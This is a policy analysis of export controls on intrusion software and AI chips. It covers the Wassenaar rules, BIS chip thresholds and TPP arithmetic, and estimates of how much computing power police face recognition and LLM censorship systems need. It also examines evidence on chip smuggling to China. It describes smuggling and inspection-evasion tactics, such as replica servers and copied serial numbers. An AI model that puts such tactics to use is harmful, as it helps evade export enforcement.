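BIS published its new rule on 21 October 2021, and it took effect on 7 March 2022. The rule added the revised Wassenaar entries to the Commerce Control List and created a licence exception, Authorized Cybersecurity Exports (ACE), which removes the licence requirement for most sales.

An American company that sells a penetration-testing program can use the exception to sell to a bank in Germany. It can also sell to a private hospital or an insurer in China, because BIS gives favourable treatment to financial companies, medical institutions and the subsidiaries of American firms. It needs a licence to sell to a Chinese software company, unless the export is for vulnerability disclosure or incident response, and it always needs one to sell to the Chinese police. It cannot use the exception for any sale to the most heavily embargoed countries.

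In every country, an exporter also cannot use the exception if it knows, or has reason to know, that someone will use the product to get into or interfere with a computer system without permission from the system's owner, operator or administrator. A spyware console is built to do that, so its maker cannot use the exception even for a sale to the German police. The testing company can, though the two products may rely on the same exploits. BIS thus separated the products by their expected use, without having to describe their code.

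The resulting rule is much closer to what the human rights groups had asked for than the 2015 proposal. BIS estimated that companies would have to file only about 170 extra licence applications a year, at a total paperwork cost of $2,520. One commenter called this a gross underestimate because the rule was so complicated, but nobody gave BIS a better figure.

BIS received only 12 comments this time and answered them in its final rule (Federal Register, 2022). Some researchers wanted a wider exemption that would cover routine exchanges of exploits and work to prevent attacks. BIS refused to change the definitions, saying that many of these activities needed no licence anyway, and promised to explain this in its guidance. Another commenter complained that before talking to a researcher, companies would have to check whether that person worked for a foreign government. BIS agreed that they sometimes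 would, but kept the requirement.

Many hacking tools can use encryption, and encryption products have their own licence exception. A spyware company might have added encryption to its product and exported it under that exception. In the final rule, BIS also closed this loophole by applying the same ban on unauthorised intrusion to both exceptions.

### How much did the controls harm security research?

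Much of the evidence in the 2015 debate that the American rule would cause harm was hypothetical. WorldECR's *Cyber surveillance* (2018) recounts that commenters gave BIS scenarios in which the rule would interfere with their work. That was reasonable, since the rule did not yet exist. But most other Wassenaar members had by then adopted the 2013 entries, and very few cases of harm from those countries became public.

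In the best-documented case, Hewlett-Packard (HP) withdrew from the November 2015 Mobile Pwn2Own contest in Tokyo because of Japan's version of the controls. HP's Zero Day Initiative had sponsored the contest, in which researchers demonstrate new ways to break into phones. HP had bought every flaw the contestants demonstrated and immediately passed the details to the phone's maker. A manager told the security news site Threatpost that HP's lawyers could find no easy way to get licences at the speed the contest required.

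HP reportedly spent more than $1 million on legal advice about Wassenaar. The manager would not confirm the figure, but the contest's organiser, Dragos Ruiu, insisted that it was "not a joke". Both said that Canada's rules were much clearer than Japan's, which suggests that some of the cost came from Japan's version of the control-list entries and not just from the common Wassenaar text.

The damage was not permanent. *Mobile Pwn2Own 2017 Returns to Tokyo* (Gorenc, 2017) announced a contest for that November with more than $500,000 in prizes. The contest was scheduled for a month before Wassenaar changed its text, so the organisers had evidently found a way to work under the old one. The transfers that had worried HP would probably count as vulnerability disclosure under the 2017 exemptions.

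The other well-known case involves Grant Willcox, a student at Northumbria University in England. In 2015 he removed several pages from his dissertation on ways around EMET, a free Microsoft program that protects computers against exploits. Export controls were only part of the reason, although The Register headlined its story *Export control laws force student to censor infosec research* (2015). Publishing the exploits openly would not have broken the Wassenaar rules, but the university's ethics board had forbidden it, and Willcox told Threatpost he feared losing his degree. When he asked the British tax and customs authority for advice, it referred him to another department without answering his question.

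The controls caused some legal expense, a cancelled sponsorship and confusion about what researchers could share. It is much less certain that they delayed fixes for dangerous flaws. Researchers seldom announce that they withheld a report for fear of the law, so the short list of public cases probably understates the harm. Even so, the 2013 entries were in force in most member states for several years without the collapse in research that some critics had predicted. The American proposal might have done more damage, because it was broader than the agreed text and would have applied to many of the world's largest security companies.

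### Did the controls curb spyware?

The clearest test of the controls is Hacking Team, an Italian company that sold the kind of system the 2013 entries described. In July 2015 an intruder published about 400 gigabytes of its data, which revealed dealings with security agencies in more than 20 countries, including Sudan. Some of these dealings predated the EU's adoption of the entries in 2015, so the customer list alone does not prove the controls failed.

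Italian authorities had given Hacking Team a blanket licence to sell its products around the world, according to testimony by Symantec's Cheri McGuire that the Carnegie Endowment quotes. The definition had worked in that the company needed a licence, but officials granted it. Italy revoked the blanket licence in 2016, after the leak, and the company then had to seek approval for individual sales outside the EU.

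Wassenaar could not have stopped Italy from issuing the licence. Each member decides which sales to approve, and the others cannot veto its decision as they could under Wassenaar's Cold War predecessor. Ruohonen and Kimppa see this discretion as central to how Wassenaar works, since states can easily agree to add a technology to the control list when each remains free to decide what to do about it.

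Companies could also move to avoid the controls. VUPEN, a French firm that sold exploits, announced in November 2014 that it was closing its operations in France and moving to Singapore, which is not a Wassenaar member. The Carnegie Endowment cites the spyware maker Gamma's activities in Switzerland as a warning that companies will look for favourable jurisdictions. Switzerland is a member, so a company that moves there would still face export controls but is betting on a more lenient licensing office. Neither example shows how much business escaped the controls.

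Israel, which has a large cybersecurity industry, is not a member of the Wassenaar Arrangement but applies its control lists. Early in 2016 its government tried to define intrusion software more rigorously. A few months later, as Hinck describes, it instead substantially reduced its licence requirements.

The controls did give prosecutors grounds to bring charges. In 2023 the public prosecutor in Munich charged four former managers of the FinFisher group, which had sold spyware once marketed by Gamma, with supplying the spyware to Turkey without an export licence. Such a prosecution would have been much harder before the EU added this kind of software to its control list. But by the time the charges came, long after the sale, the business had collapsed.

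The controls therefore seem to have constrained some European companies, but there is little sign that they reduced the overall supply of spyware, which is hard to estimate because the market is secretive. Governments treated the list as insufficient. The EU added its catch-all control for cyber-surveillance items in 2021, and the United States began putting spyware companies on the Entity List.

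### What carries over to AI

In AI surveillance, integration software corresponds to the spyware console, and a face recognition model, or a paper on how to train one, corresponds to an exploit. The Wassenaar experience favours controlling the assembled product, because the serious trouble began when members extended the entry to the knowledge behind it. The network surveillance entry is the better model for drafting such a control. A rule could cover only products that match faces in live video, link them to national identity records and alert the police to people on a watchlist. A product would have to do all three, so the rule would not cover a phone that unlocks when it recognises its owner.

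Such a rule would still cover systems that police use lawfully, and the American test for separating spyware from testing tools would not help. The test is whether the owner of the computer system has agreed to the intrusion, but police often own a city's camera network, and the people walking past the cameras have not agreed to anything. Regulators would have to rely more on who the customer is and what it has done before.

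Researchers who test AI systems would need an explicit exemption from the start. For example, someone might obtain a police face-matching program to measure how often it misidentifies Uyghurs, then send the results and the test software to a colleague abroad. An exemption copied from the 2017 text would probably not be enough, because that text covers technical information but not software, and it protects reports to people who can fix a flaw. The police force or its supplier may not want to fix this flaw, and the researcher may want to warn a journalist or a human rights group instead.

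Agreeing on a common list would not make countries apply the same controls, either. Under the same 2013 text, Italy issued a blanket licence, a sponsor withdrew in Japan, and the United States proposed requiring licences for exports to every country but one. Adding AI surveillance to the Wassenaar lists would also require consensus among the members, which include Russia but not China, the largest exporter of the technology.

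## Do chip controls reach the chips that surveillance uses?

Regulators can describe chips more easily than spyware because they can measure how fast a chip calculates. The United States began restricting AI chips on this basis in October 2022, with a Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule whose concerns included surveillance. *Comments on the Advanced Computing/Supercomputing IFR* (2024), by researchers at the Washington think tank CNAS, lists the uses that BIS wanted to restrict when it updated the rule a year later, including "high-tech surveillance applications", military planning and weapons of mass destruction.

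BIS worried most about large general-purpose models, which take thousands of chips to train. A city police force that matches faces may not need any chip fast enough to require a licence.

### How BIS measures a chip

AI chips have their own entry on the Commerce Control List, 3A090, which covers chips mainly on the basis of total processing performance (TPP) and performance density. The Bureau of Industry and Security introduced the entry's current structure in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) and gives the full text in *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025).

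TPP is based on the multiply-accumulate, a step in which the chip multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a third. AI models consist largely of such steps. The formula is:

TPP = 2 × trillions of multiply-accumulates per second × bit length

The bit length is the number of binary digits in each number the chip multiplies. The 2 follows an industry convention of counting each multiply-accumulate as two operations. Exporters must use the highest speed the manufacturer advertises, even if the chip never reaches it. A chip that performs 600 trillion 8-bit operations a second has a TPP of 4,800, and so does one that performs 300 trillion 16-bit operations a second.

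Performance density is TPP divided by the chip's silicon area in square millimetres, counting only silicon with modern, non-planar transistors. Controls based on it cover small, efficient chips that a buyer could combine into a powerful machine.

| Part of the entry | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a | 4,800 or more | Any |
| 3A090.a | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b | 2,400 to under 4,800 | 1.6 to under 5.92 |
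| 3A090.b | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to under 5.92 |

Neither part applies to a chip, whatever its density, if its TPP is below 4,800 and its maker did not design or market it for data centres.

The November 2026 rule changed which destinations require a licence, but Morrison Foerster's summary of the rule lists no change to these thresholds. Exporters now need a licence for Country Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, which include China, Russia and much of the Middle East. They also need one for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, unless the buyer is a qualifying company headquartered in the United States.

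### Which chips need a licence?

Nvidia's H200 is a data-centre chip for training and running large models. It can perform about 990 trillion 8-bit multiply-accumulates a second, so its TPP is 2 × 990 × 8 = 15,840, more than three times the main threshold.

The Nvidia T4, introduced in 2018, is a common card for inference, which means running a model that is already trained. It performs 65 trillion 8-bit multiply-accumulate operations per second, so its total processing performance (TPP) is 2 × 65 × 8 = 1,040, well below the lowest TPP figure in the entry, 1,600.

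The same calculation for some other Nvidia products, using the company's advertised speeds and approximate chip sizes, gives a less tidy picture.

| Product | Main use | TPP | Performance density | Within 3A090? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H200 | Training and running large models | 15,840 | 19.5 | Yes |
| H20 | Running large models, made for China | 2,368 | 2.9 | No |
| L4 | Inference | 1,936 | 6.6 | Yes |
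| RTX 4070 | Gaming | 1,866 | 6.3 | No, because of the data-centre exclusion |
| T4 | Inference | 1,040 | 1.9 | No |

The thresholds cover some ordinary inference hardware. The L4, a small card well suited to video analysis, falls within the entry because of its performance density. But the RTX 4070 uses the same chip design with fewer circuits switched on, and gamers in China can buy it without a US licence. CNAS's researchers considered the problem of separating data-centre chips from consumer ones to some extent intractable.

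A manufacturer can design a chip to fall just under a numerical limit. The H20, for example, is 32 points below the 2,400 threshold, and its density is just under 3.2.

### How many cards would the city police need?

The police in the running example have to find and match the faces in 20,000 frames a second from their 10,000 cameras. Developers publish how much calculation their models need. A mid-sized version of SCRFD, an openly available face detector, takes about 10 billion multiply-accumulates to search a 640-by-480-pixel image. A full-HD frame has 6.75 times as many pixels, so it should take about 67.5 billion. The large, 100-layer version of ArcFace, a widely used face-recognition method, takes about 12 billion to describe each face with 512 numbers.

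The remaining inputs are assumptions: each frame contains five faces on average, and the police compare every face with photographs of all 10 million residents instead of a short watchlist.

| Task | Calculation | Trillion multiply-accumulates per second |
|---|---|---|
| Finding faces | 20,000 frames × 67.5 billion | 1,350 |
| Describing faces | 100,000 faces × 12 billion | 1,200 |
| Comparing faces | 100,000 faces × 10 million photographs × 512 | 512 |
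| Total | | 3,062 |

A T4 can perform at most 65 trillion operations a second, but chips rarely sustain their advertised speed. If the police get a quarter of it, about 16 trillion, they need roughly 190 T4s, which fill 24 servers at eight per server.

The estimate could easily be off several-fold. Busy stations have far more than five faces in view, and empty streets at night have none. The cards also have to decompress the video, which they do on separate circuits that TPP does not count. Nvidia advertises that one T4 can decompress 38 full-HD streams, so a force that decompresses every frame from every camera would need about 260 cards for decompression alone.

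None of this changes whether the chips need a license, because the thresholds in 3A090 apply to each chip, not to the number a customer buys. If the true requirement were ten times higher, the police would need 1,900 T4s, but still no card would meet the definition. About 105 RTX 4070 gaming cards could also meet the original requirement.

In a large training run, thousands of chips have to exchange results constantly, so a cluster of slow chips wastes much of its time waiting. Face recognition can be split almost perfectly across chips, because one card can process the cameras on one street without using another card's results from the next. Police who are denied the fastest chips therefore need some extra money, electricity and floor space, but their system still works.

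The chips could also go in the cameras. A camera that finds and describes the faces in its own footage needs a chip rated at about 2 trillion operations a second, allowing for the same inefficiency. At 8 bits, that is a TPP of about 16, one hundredth of the lowest threshold. Many recent phones have faster AI processors.

Training the face recognition model in the first place is not much of an obstacle either. Researchers at CNAS estimate that training a leading narrow model, such as one that classifies images, takes tens to hundreds of controlled chips. Developers could also train such models fairly cheaply on gaming cards. Once a company has trained a model, it can install it in every city.

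### Language models that screen speech

Chip controls may matter more for censorship with large language models. As a rule of thumb, a model performs one multiply-accumulate per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word) it reads. A censor screening a billion posts a day, each 100 tokens long, would need to process about 1.16 million tokens a second.

A model with 70 billion parameters would need about 81,000 trillion multiply-accumulates a second for this, more than 26 times as many as the city's face recognition system needs. If the chips ran at a quarter of their advertised speed, the censor would need about 330 H200s or 5,000 T4s. Having the model also write out its reasoning about each post would require much more computation.

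The older cards are even less practical because they have less memory. DeepSeek-R1, for example, has 671 billion parameters. At one byte per parameter, five H200s have enough memory to hold it, but it would take at least 42 T4s, which would have to pass data back and forth for every word.

But a censor can avoid most of this expense by screening posts with a smaller model first. A model with 7 billion parameters needs a tenth of the computing power, about 500 T4s, and could pass only doubtful posts to a larger model. If one post in a hundred were doubtful, the larger model would need only three or four H200s. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that smaller models and more efficient algorithms are weakening the link between advanced chips and AI capability. The paper is about the race to build frontier models, but its argument applies more strongly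 to a censor, who does not need the best model.

A single police office needs even less computing power. A local bureau that uses a large model to summarise case files might manage with one server of eight H200s. To deny the bureau those eight chips, a chip control would have to stop almost every chip from getting through, and CNAS's researchers expected smugglers to be able to move thousands of chips a year or more.

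### The case for controlling chips

Controlled chips are easy to define because exporters only have to apply a formula, and officials can check the result. For certain sales to China, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) requires an independent American laboratory to test samples from each shipment. Nobody could test a surveillance program in the same way for its likely effect on dissidents.

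Chips are also physical objects that customs officers can count, and few factories can make the advanced ones. BIS uses this bottleneck by requiring a factory that makes a sufficiently advanced processor for another company to presume that the chip falls within 3A090.a unless it can show otherwise. One way has been to confirm that the finished chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors. A T4 is well below that threshold, with about 14 billion. The November 2026 rule narrowed the options for rebutting the presumption for some chip designers, depending on where they or their parent companies are based.

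In 2020, Flynn compared the inputs to AI as targets for export controls and ranked chipmaking machines first. Firms in the United States, Japan and the Netherlands held 94% of the market for these machines. A single company made the most advanced photolithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon. It made a few dozen a year and sold them for $116 million each. These machines are hard to copy and even harder to smuggle.

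Flynn ranked chips lower because broad controls on them, without stricter controls on the machines that make them, would encourage China to make its own. Flynn's example was the Sunway TaihuLight supercomputer. When the United States stopped Intel from supplying its processors, China used locally designed ones, and the supercomputer was the world's fastest for two years. Flynn also considered software with narrow uses and trained algorithms useful targets, but general-purpose software and most datasets poor ones.

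This ranking does not fully apply to repression. Flynn asked how democracies could keep China dependent on them for cutting-edge chips, and restricting the most advanced machines serves that purpose. But a T4-class chip needs only a manufacturing process from the late 2010s. Restricting older machines as well would affect the makers of cars and household appliances long before it affected cameras already on the street. Flynn did support narrow end-use and end-user controls on chips, partly because continued sales would preserve some leverage over human rights.

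### What would a lower threshold catch?

BIS could in principle lower the threshold enough to cover the T4, and it has already written a description that broad. Berkeley Lab's *U.S. Drops New Export Controls on the Chinese Semiconductor* explains that the October 2022 rule also added chips capable of 8 trillion operations a second to a lower-tier entry, 3A991. That entry does not by itself require a licence for ordinary sales to China.

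To cover the T4, a licence requirement would have to start at a TPP of about 1,000. It would also have to drop the exclusion for products outside data centres, because otherwise the police could buy gaming cards instead. The requirement would then cover mid-range gaming computers, workstations for architects and film editors, and much of the hardware that hospitals use to analyse scans. Businesses use the same cards to inspect products on assembly lines or translate documents. To reach the chips inside smart cameras, BIS would have to set the threshold even lower, which would also cover many phones.

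A chip's performance does not indicate whether it will be used for repression. A T4 that compares faces for the police performs the same multiplications as one that looks for tumours, and their TPP is identical. Speed is at least a rough guide to the frontier training that worries the government, since few customers other than AI developers need thousands of the fastest chips, but it does not help identify chips meant for face recognition. If chips like the T4 required licences, licensing officers would receive many applications from harmless buyers and would still have to ask who each customer was to find the harmful ones.

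Adding up a customer's chips does not solve the problem either. The November 2026 rule on data centres does this but sets the limit at a combined TPP of 12 million. Thirteen H200s, with a combined TPP of about 206,000, could run the city's face recognition system. A data centre could therefore host more than 50 such systems before reaching the limit.

### Selling the H200 to China

American policy on selling AI chips to China changed direction several times in 2025 and 2026. The government halted sales of Nvidia's H20 in April 2025, then told the company three months later that it could resume them (Becher, 2025, *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*). On 8 December, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the much faster H200, and that AMD could sell its comparable MI325X, in return for a 25% fee to the US government, according to the law firm Pillsbury.

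Since 15 January 2026, BIS has decided case by case whether to license exports to China and Macau of chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. It had previously presumed that it would refuse such licences. The applicant must show that the exports will not delay chips for American customers, and shipments to China may not exceed half the number sold for use in the United States. The buyer must screen its remote users. BIS justified these conditions on grounds of national security and the supply of chips to American companies, and none of them depends on whether the buyer makes surveillance or censorship systems. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, said in its announcement that the sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem".

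AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026) quotes Kessler telling Congress in July that H200 exports had so far been "minimal". By August the first H200s had reached ByteDance and Tencent, but most of each company's allowance, thought to be up to 100,000 chips, had to stay outside mainland China, according to James's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (2026). The Chinese government was limiting imports to encourage the use of domestic chips.

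BIS approved far more chips than were delivered. Records released by a US House committee list more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips that BIS approved for China between December 2025 and May 2026, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). The entries are marked "Approved, not shipped".

These decisions probably make little difference to face recognition, since the police could already run it on cards that need no licence. They matter more for language models, since ByteDance and Tencent both sell AI censorship tools. No public evidence shows that either company uses H200s for censorship, and both have many commercial uses for them. But a government that still counted surveillance and censorship among its main reasons for controlling chips would have had grounds to question these two buyers in particular.

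Because the H200 requires a licence, BIS can still apply its human rights policy to each application, which it cannot do for a T4. But officials may not look closely. Kessler pressed staff to approve H200 sales faster, according to three people cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*. Checking how the chips are used after they are sold is harder. Tang and Tran (2026), in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, a memo for the Institute for Security and Technology, warn that buyers can redirect chips once they are in China and hide the real user behind a shell company. Even an inspector who found the right data centre could not tell by looking at the H200s whether they were being used to recommend videos or delete them.

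## How many controlled chips are diverted to barred buyers?

Smugglers probably moved several hundred thousand controlled AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. Nobody has counted them, so the published totals come from statistical models based on court documents, press investigations and online advertisements. In the most detailed model, the highest plausible total is more than five times the lowest.

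Most of these researchers wanted to know how much smuggling helps Chinese companies build frontier AI. Police facial recognition needs so few chips that smuggling too small to matter for frontier AI could still equip police in many cities.

### The CNAS estimate for 2024

CNAS (2023) guessed that hundreds of controlled AI chips, or perhaps the low thousands, would reach China that year. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) gave a median estimate of about 140,000 for 2024, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand.

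The researchers modelled two routes. In one, shell companies buy fairly small numbers of chips from resellers in third countries and send them on. In the other, smugglers set up working cloud companies abroad, buy in bulk from server makers and divert part of the stock. Both calculations depend on unknown figures, such as how many front companies exist and how much each one orders. The researchers gave each unknown a plausible range based on reported cases, then drew random values from these ranges and added up the chips many times. The spread of the totals is a fair measure of the uncertainty only if the ranges were sensible.

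As a rough check, CNAS also searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips. Listings that gave the seller's stock averaged about 1,200 chips for whole servers and 400 for cards, which implied a total of around 100,000 H100s, Nvidia's leading chip of 2023. CNAS calls these data patchy and probably unreliable. The total could be too high, because sellers may advertise chips they do not have or that another seller has also listed. It could also be too low, because a large buyer with a regular supplier does not need a public marketplace.

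In 2024, smuggling provided an estimated 1% to 40% of the computing power China acquired for training, or about 10% if the median estimate is right.

### Epoch AI's two routes to one number

The research group Epoch AI published a larger estimate in *Diversion and resale* (April 2026). The estimate measures smuggling in H100-equivalents, which count each chip by its speed at 8-bit arithmetic. An older A100 counts as about a third of an H100, and a newer B200 counts as more than two. The H100 calculates as fast as the H200 but has less memory.

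Epoch AI made two estimates of the total number of chips smuggled to China, reasoning that each chip must first be diverted and then sold to a user there.

Epoch AI's diversion estimate starts from a database of indictments and press investigations covering about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI reduced this figure to account for false allegations and chips that never reached China, then raised it to account for undetected smuggling. It assumed that authorities and journalists detect about a quarter of the total, partly because studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud find detection rates of 25% and 33%. This assumption is the weakest step, because Epoch AI considers rates from 10% to 80% plausible and smuggling may not resemble either kind of fraud.

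Epoch AI estimated resales by multiplying the number of vendors in China by the number of chips each one sells. It assumed there were between 38 and 150 vendors in 2024, based on reporters' counts, and that most sold between about 200 and 12,000 chips a year. It then added a margin for buyers who arrange their own smuggling. A few very large vendors can raise the total enormously, so the upper end of the range is much less certain than the lower end.

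| Estimate | Period | H100-equivalents (median) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS, as converted by Epoch AI | 2024 | 103,000 | 13,000–599,000 |
| Epoch AI, both methods | 2024 | 159,000 | 64,000–419,000 |
| Epoch AI, both methods | 2025 | 480,000 | 189,000–1.3 million |
| Epoch AI, diversion only | To end of 2025 | 530,000 | 180,000–1.6 million |
| Epoch AI, resale only | To end of 2025 | 700,000 | 230,000–2.3 million |
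| Epoch AI, both methods | To end of 2025 | 660,000 | 290,000–1.6 million |
| ChinaTalk | To end of 2025 | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million |

The median of 660,000 would be about a third of China's total AI computing power. Epoch AI got the median by averaging random draws from the two estimates, and it acknowledges that this narrows the range. The two estimates also use some of the same press reports and may include some of the same chips, so the real uncertainty is probably wider than the table suggests.

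The three groups' estimates are fairly close, but they are not independent. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, projected its 2025 figure from the CNAS estimate for 2024, and Epoch AI took much of its resale model from CNAS. If CNAS misjudged how much a typical vendor sells, all three totals are off in the same direction.

None of the three relied mainly on trade statistics, which can point to a transit country but don't show where the chips go next. Malaysia's imports of advanced graphics processors rose by more than 3,400% in early 2025, according to the business news site Quartz. Some of those chips may have gone on to China, but others may have been meant for the large data centres that companies were building in Malaysia at the time.

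### What the court cases add

Two cases account for about nine-tenths of Epoch AI's database, so the diversion estimate depends heavily on them.

The larger case involves Super Micro Computer, an American server maker. In March 2026, federal prosecutors in New York charged one of its senior vice presidents and two others with conspiring to smuggle servers to China in 2024 and 2025 (Broadband Breakfast, *3 Men Charged with Conspiring to Smuggle U.S. AI to China*, 2026). Prosecutors say that $2.5 billion worth of servers went to a front company, and that brokers sent most of them on to China. In the indictment, they explicitly place only $510 million worth there. Epoch AI therefore counted between half and all of the $2.5 billion as diverted.

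The other is Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore. By late 2025 it had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but when Nvidia catalogued the company's data centres, it found the equivalent of about 86,000. Epoch AI entered the missing 50,000 in its database, but its model allows for the possibility that none went to China.

On 8 December 2026, prosecutors connected the two cases in a new indictment. It accuses Shuwei Shao, a Chinese businessman, of financing servers for Megaspeed and its customers and arranging the servers' shipment to China with two of the men charged in March (Oreskovic 2026, *DOJ charges three tech executives in Nvidia chip smuggling scheme involving Megaspeed*). Prosecutors say some of those customers had ties to the Chinese military. Epoch AI had treated Megaspeed and the front company as separate buyers with different suppliers. If both entries include some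 of the same servers, its database counts those servers twice. None of these charges has come to trial.

The other cases are much smaller. In one, which rests on an admission made in a plea deal, 1,776 H100s handled by a company called Hao Global are believed to have reached China. Singapore charged three men with fraud in February 2025 over server sales worth $390 million. In March 2026 American prosecutors charged three people with conspiring to obtain millions of dollars' worth of chips from a Californian company and ship them through Thailand, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged with Conspiring to Smuggle*. Because the charge is conspiracy, the value of those chips should not be added to the total that arrived.

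Inspections have a poor record in these cases. The Korea Times' *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026) reports that the defendants in the Super Micro case allegedly showed inspectors replica servers after the real ones had left for China. Gregory Allen, an AI policy specialist, told a congressional committee that smugglers had copied the serial numbers of missing servers onto other machines. A broker who called himself William arranged an order for 2,400 H100s, which was so large that Nvidia insisted on seeing the equipment installed. The chips were in a Malaysian data centre when the inspectors came, and went to China afterwards.

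Comparing records seems to work better. The gap at Megaspeed came to light because someone could compare Nvidia's catalogue with the import figures. BIS put a hold on shipments to the front company in the Super Micro case long before the charges became public, though how it became suspicious is not known.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, used to say there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". Kessler, the head of BIS, told lawmakers in 2025 that diversion was "a fact". In December 2026, Huang testified that diversion was hard for Nvidia to control because it probably happened several customers down the chain.

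### How many police systems could a leak supply?

Thirteen H100s would be enough for the running example's 10,000 cameras, under the same assumptions that gave 190 T4s. Epoch AI's median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents would therefore supply about 50,000 such systems, and its lower bound about 22,000. Both figures far exceed the number of cities with 10 million people, of which there are only a few dozen.

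One of the smaller cases in Epoch AI's database is a merchant in Shenzhen with 60 A100s, equivalent to 19 H100s. Those chips would make no difference to a company training a frontier model, but they could run face recognition for the whole city. William's single order, worth $120 million at $50,000 a chip, could do the same for about 180 cities. Even at that smuggler's price, the 13 chips needed for one city would cost $650,000.

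Even if the authorities stopped 99% of the median flow, the remaining 6,600 chips would still be enough for about 500 cities. Stopping that many would serve a policy aimed at frontier AI very well, but would barely help one aimed at cameras.

Enforcement has a better chance against the censor who screens a billion posts a day and needs about 330 H100s for the calculations alone. William's order would be enough for seven such censors. Stopping 99% of smuggling would at least make such a system slower and more expensive to assemble, especially for a province or small country that had to compete with AI companies for the remaining smuggled chips.

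These figures describe what smuggled chips could do, but no estimate shows how many went to police or censors, because the evidence on resale comes from sellers and rarely identifies the final user. William's customer made electrical appliances. The police have little reason to buy smuggled chips, since they can match faces on cards that need no licence, while Chinese AI companies have a much stronger motive.

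### The comparison with Russia

Western governments have more experience with diversion under their export restrictions on Russia, which they tightened sharply after it invaded Ukraine in February 2022. Researchers at the Kyiv School of Economics used customs records to track imports of "battlefield goods", the chips and other components found in Russian weapons. Russia imported about $8.8 billion of these goods in the first ten months of 2023, only about 10% less than before the invasion. Nikkei Asia examined large shipments of American-brand chips to Russia in 2022 and found that about three-quarters came from Hong Kong or mainland China.

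These numbers are more reliable than the ones for AI chips because the researchers could see individual transactions. But much of the Russian trade is in cheap components that many companies make and thousands of distributors stock, while a server full of H100s costs hundreds of thousands of dollars, comes from a handful of suppliers and needs a data centre. Governments should therefore be able to control AI servers better than they controlled missile components.

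Regulators should not expect to do better with the chips used for surveillance. A T4 or a camera processor is small, fairly cheap and available from resellers almost everywhere. If BIS lowered its thresholds to cover them, the Russian figures would probably predict the results better than the record on H100s.

### Who checks where the chips go?

BIS has few people for this work. In 2023 one export control officer covered Southeast Asia and Australasia, the region that several of the largest alleged diversions passed through. BIS completes more than 1,000 end-use checks in a typical year, but these cover every kind of item it controls, worldwide.

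The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had a budget of $191 million when CNAS reported in June 2025, and the White House had asked Congress to raise it to $313 million for fiscal year 2026. The enforcement budget was about $55 million and had fallen in real terms, even though BIS had taken on the Russian restrictions and the chip controls in the meantime. CNAS estimates that the smugglers in just three reported cases made about $140 million in profit.

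More staff would help, but the system lets smugglers move faster than investigators. According to CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), anyone can set up a shell company online in hours or days for a few thousand dollars, while investigators may need years to expose it and put it on the Entity List. Exporters who check names against the list can also miss a listed company's unlisted subsidiary. The November 2026 licence requirement for Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand lets BIS question a buyer before the chips leave, but it also gives the same officials more applications to read.

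CNAS has proposed some cheaper measures. BIS could require companies to report every export or transfer of a controlled chip, giving it records to compare. Congress could give whistleblowers a share of the fines, as the US financial regulator already does. Employees of a server maker or data centre may well notice a fake inspection before BIS does. CNAS expects such a scheme to pay for itself, since several cases reported in 2024 could each have brought penalties of over $200 million.

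### Can a chip prove where it is?

The most ambitious proposal is location verification, in which a trusted server sends a short signal to the chip and the chip must reply immediately. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if a server in Kuala Lumpur gets a reply within four milliseconds, the chip is within about 400 kilometres. China is more than 1,500 kilometres away, so the reply shows that the chip is not there, without revealing its address or what it is calculating.

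A smuggler cannot fake a fast answer by slowing the connection, because extra delay can only make a chip seem farther away. But a congested network might make an honest customer's chip look suspicious. A smuggler could also try to extract the secret key that identifies the chip and have another device answer from Malaysia. CNAS warns that the security features on commercial chips are not usually designed to resist a well-resourced attacker with physical access to the chip, and would need considerable strengthening.

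The Chip Security Act, a bill first introduced in May 2025, would require exporters to secure advanced chips with a mechanism for detecting diversion. The chip industry's trade association opposed it in March 2026, calling its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Nvidia belongs to the association, but Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsored the bill, said the company's representatives reacted in private technical discussions with "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not comment. In December 2025, Nvidia had announced a tool that lets customers monitor their chips across data centres and could indicate which country the chips are in.

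The bill might not lead to location checks. Under the version a House committee passed in March 2026, the Commerce Department could choose periodic on-site audits instead. Rehman (2026), a writer with no legal training, sensibly objects in the blog post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that periodic audits need not be unannounced, and that a company with notice of a visit can hide the evidence. The replica servers in the Super Micro case suggest that this is a real danger. Rehman also objects to the deadlines, which give the department up to a year to impose the first requirement.

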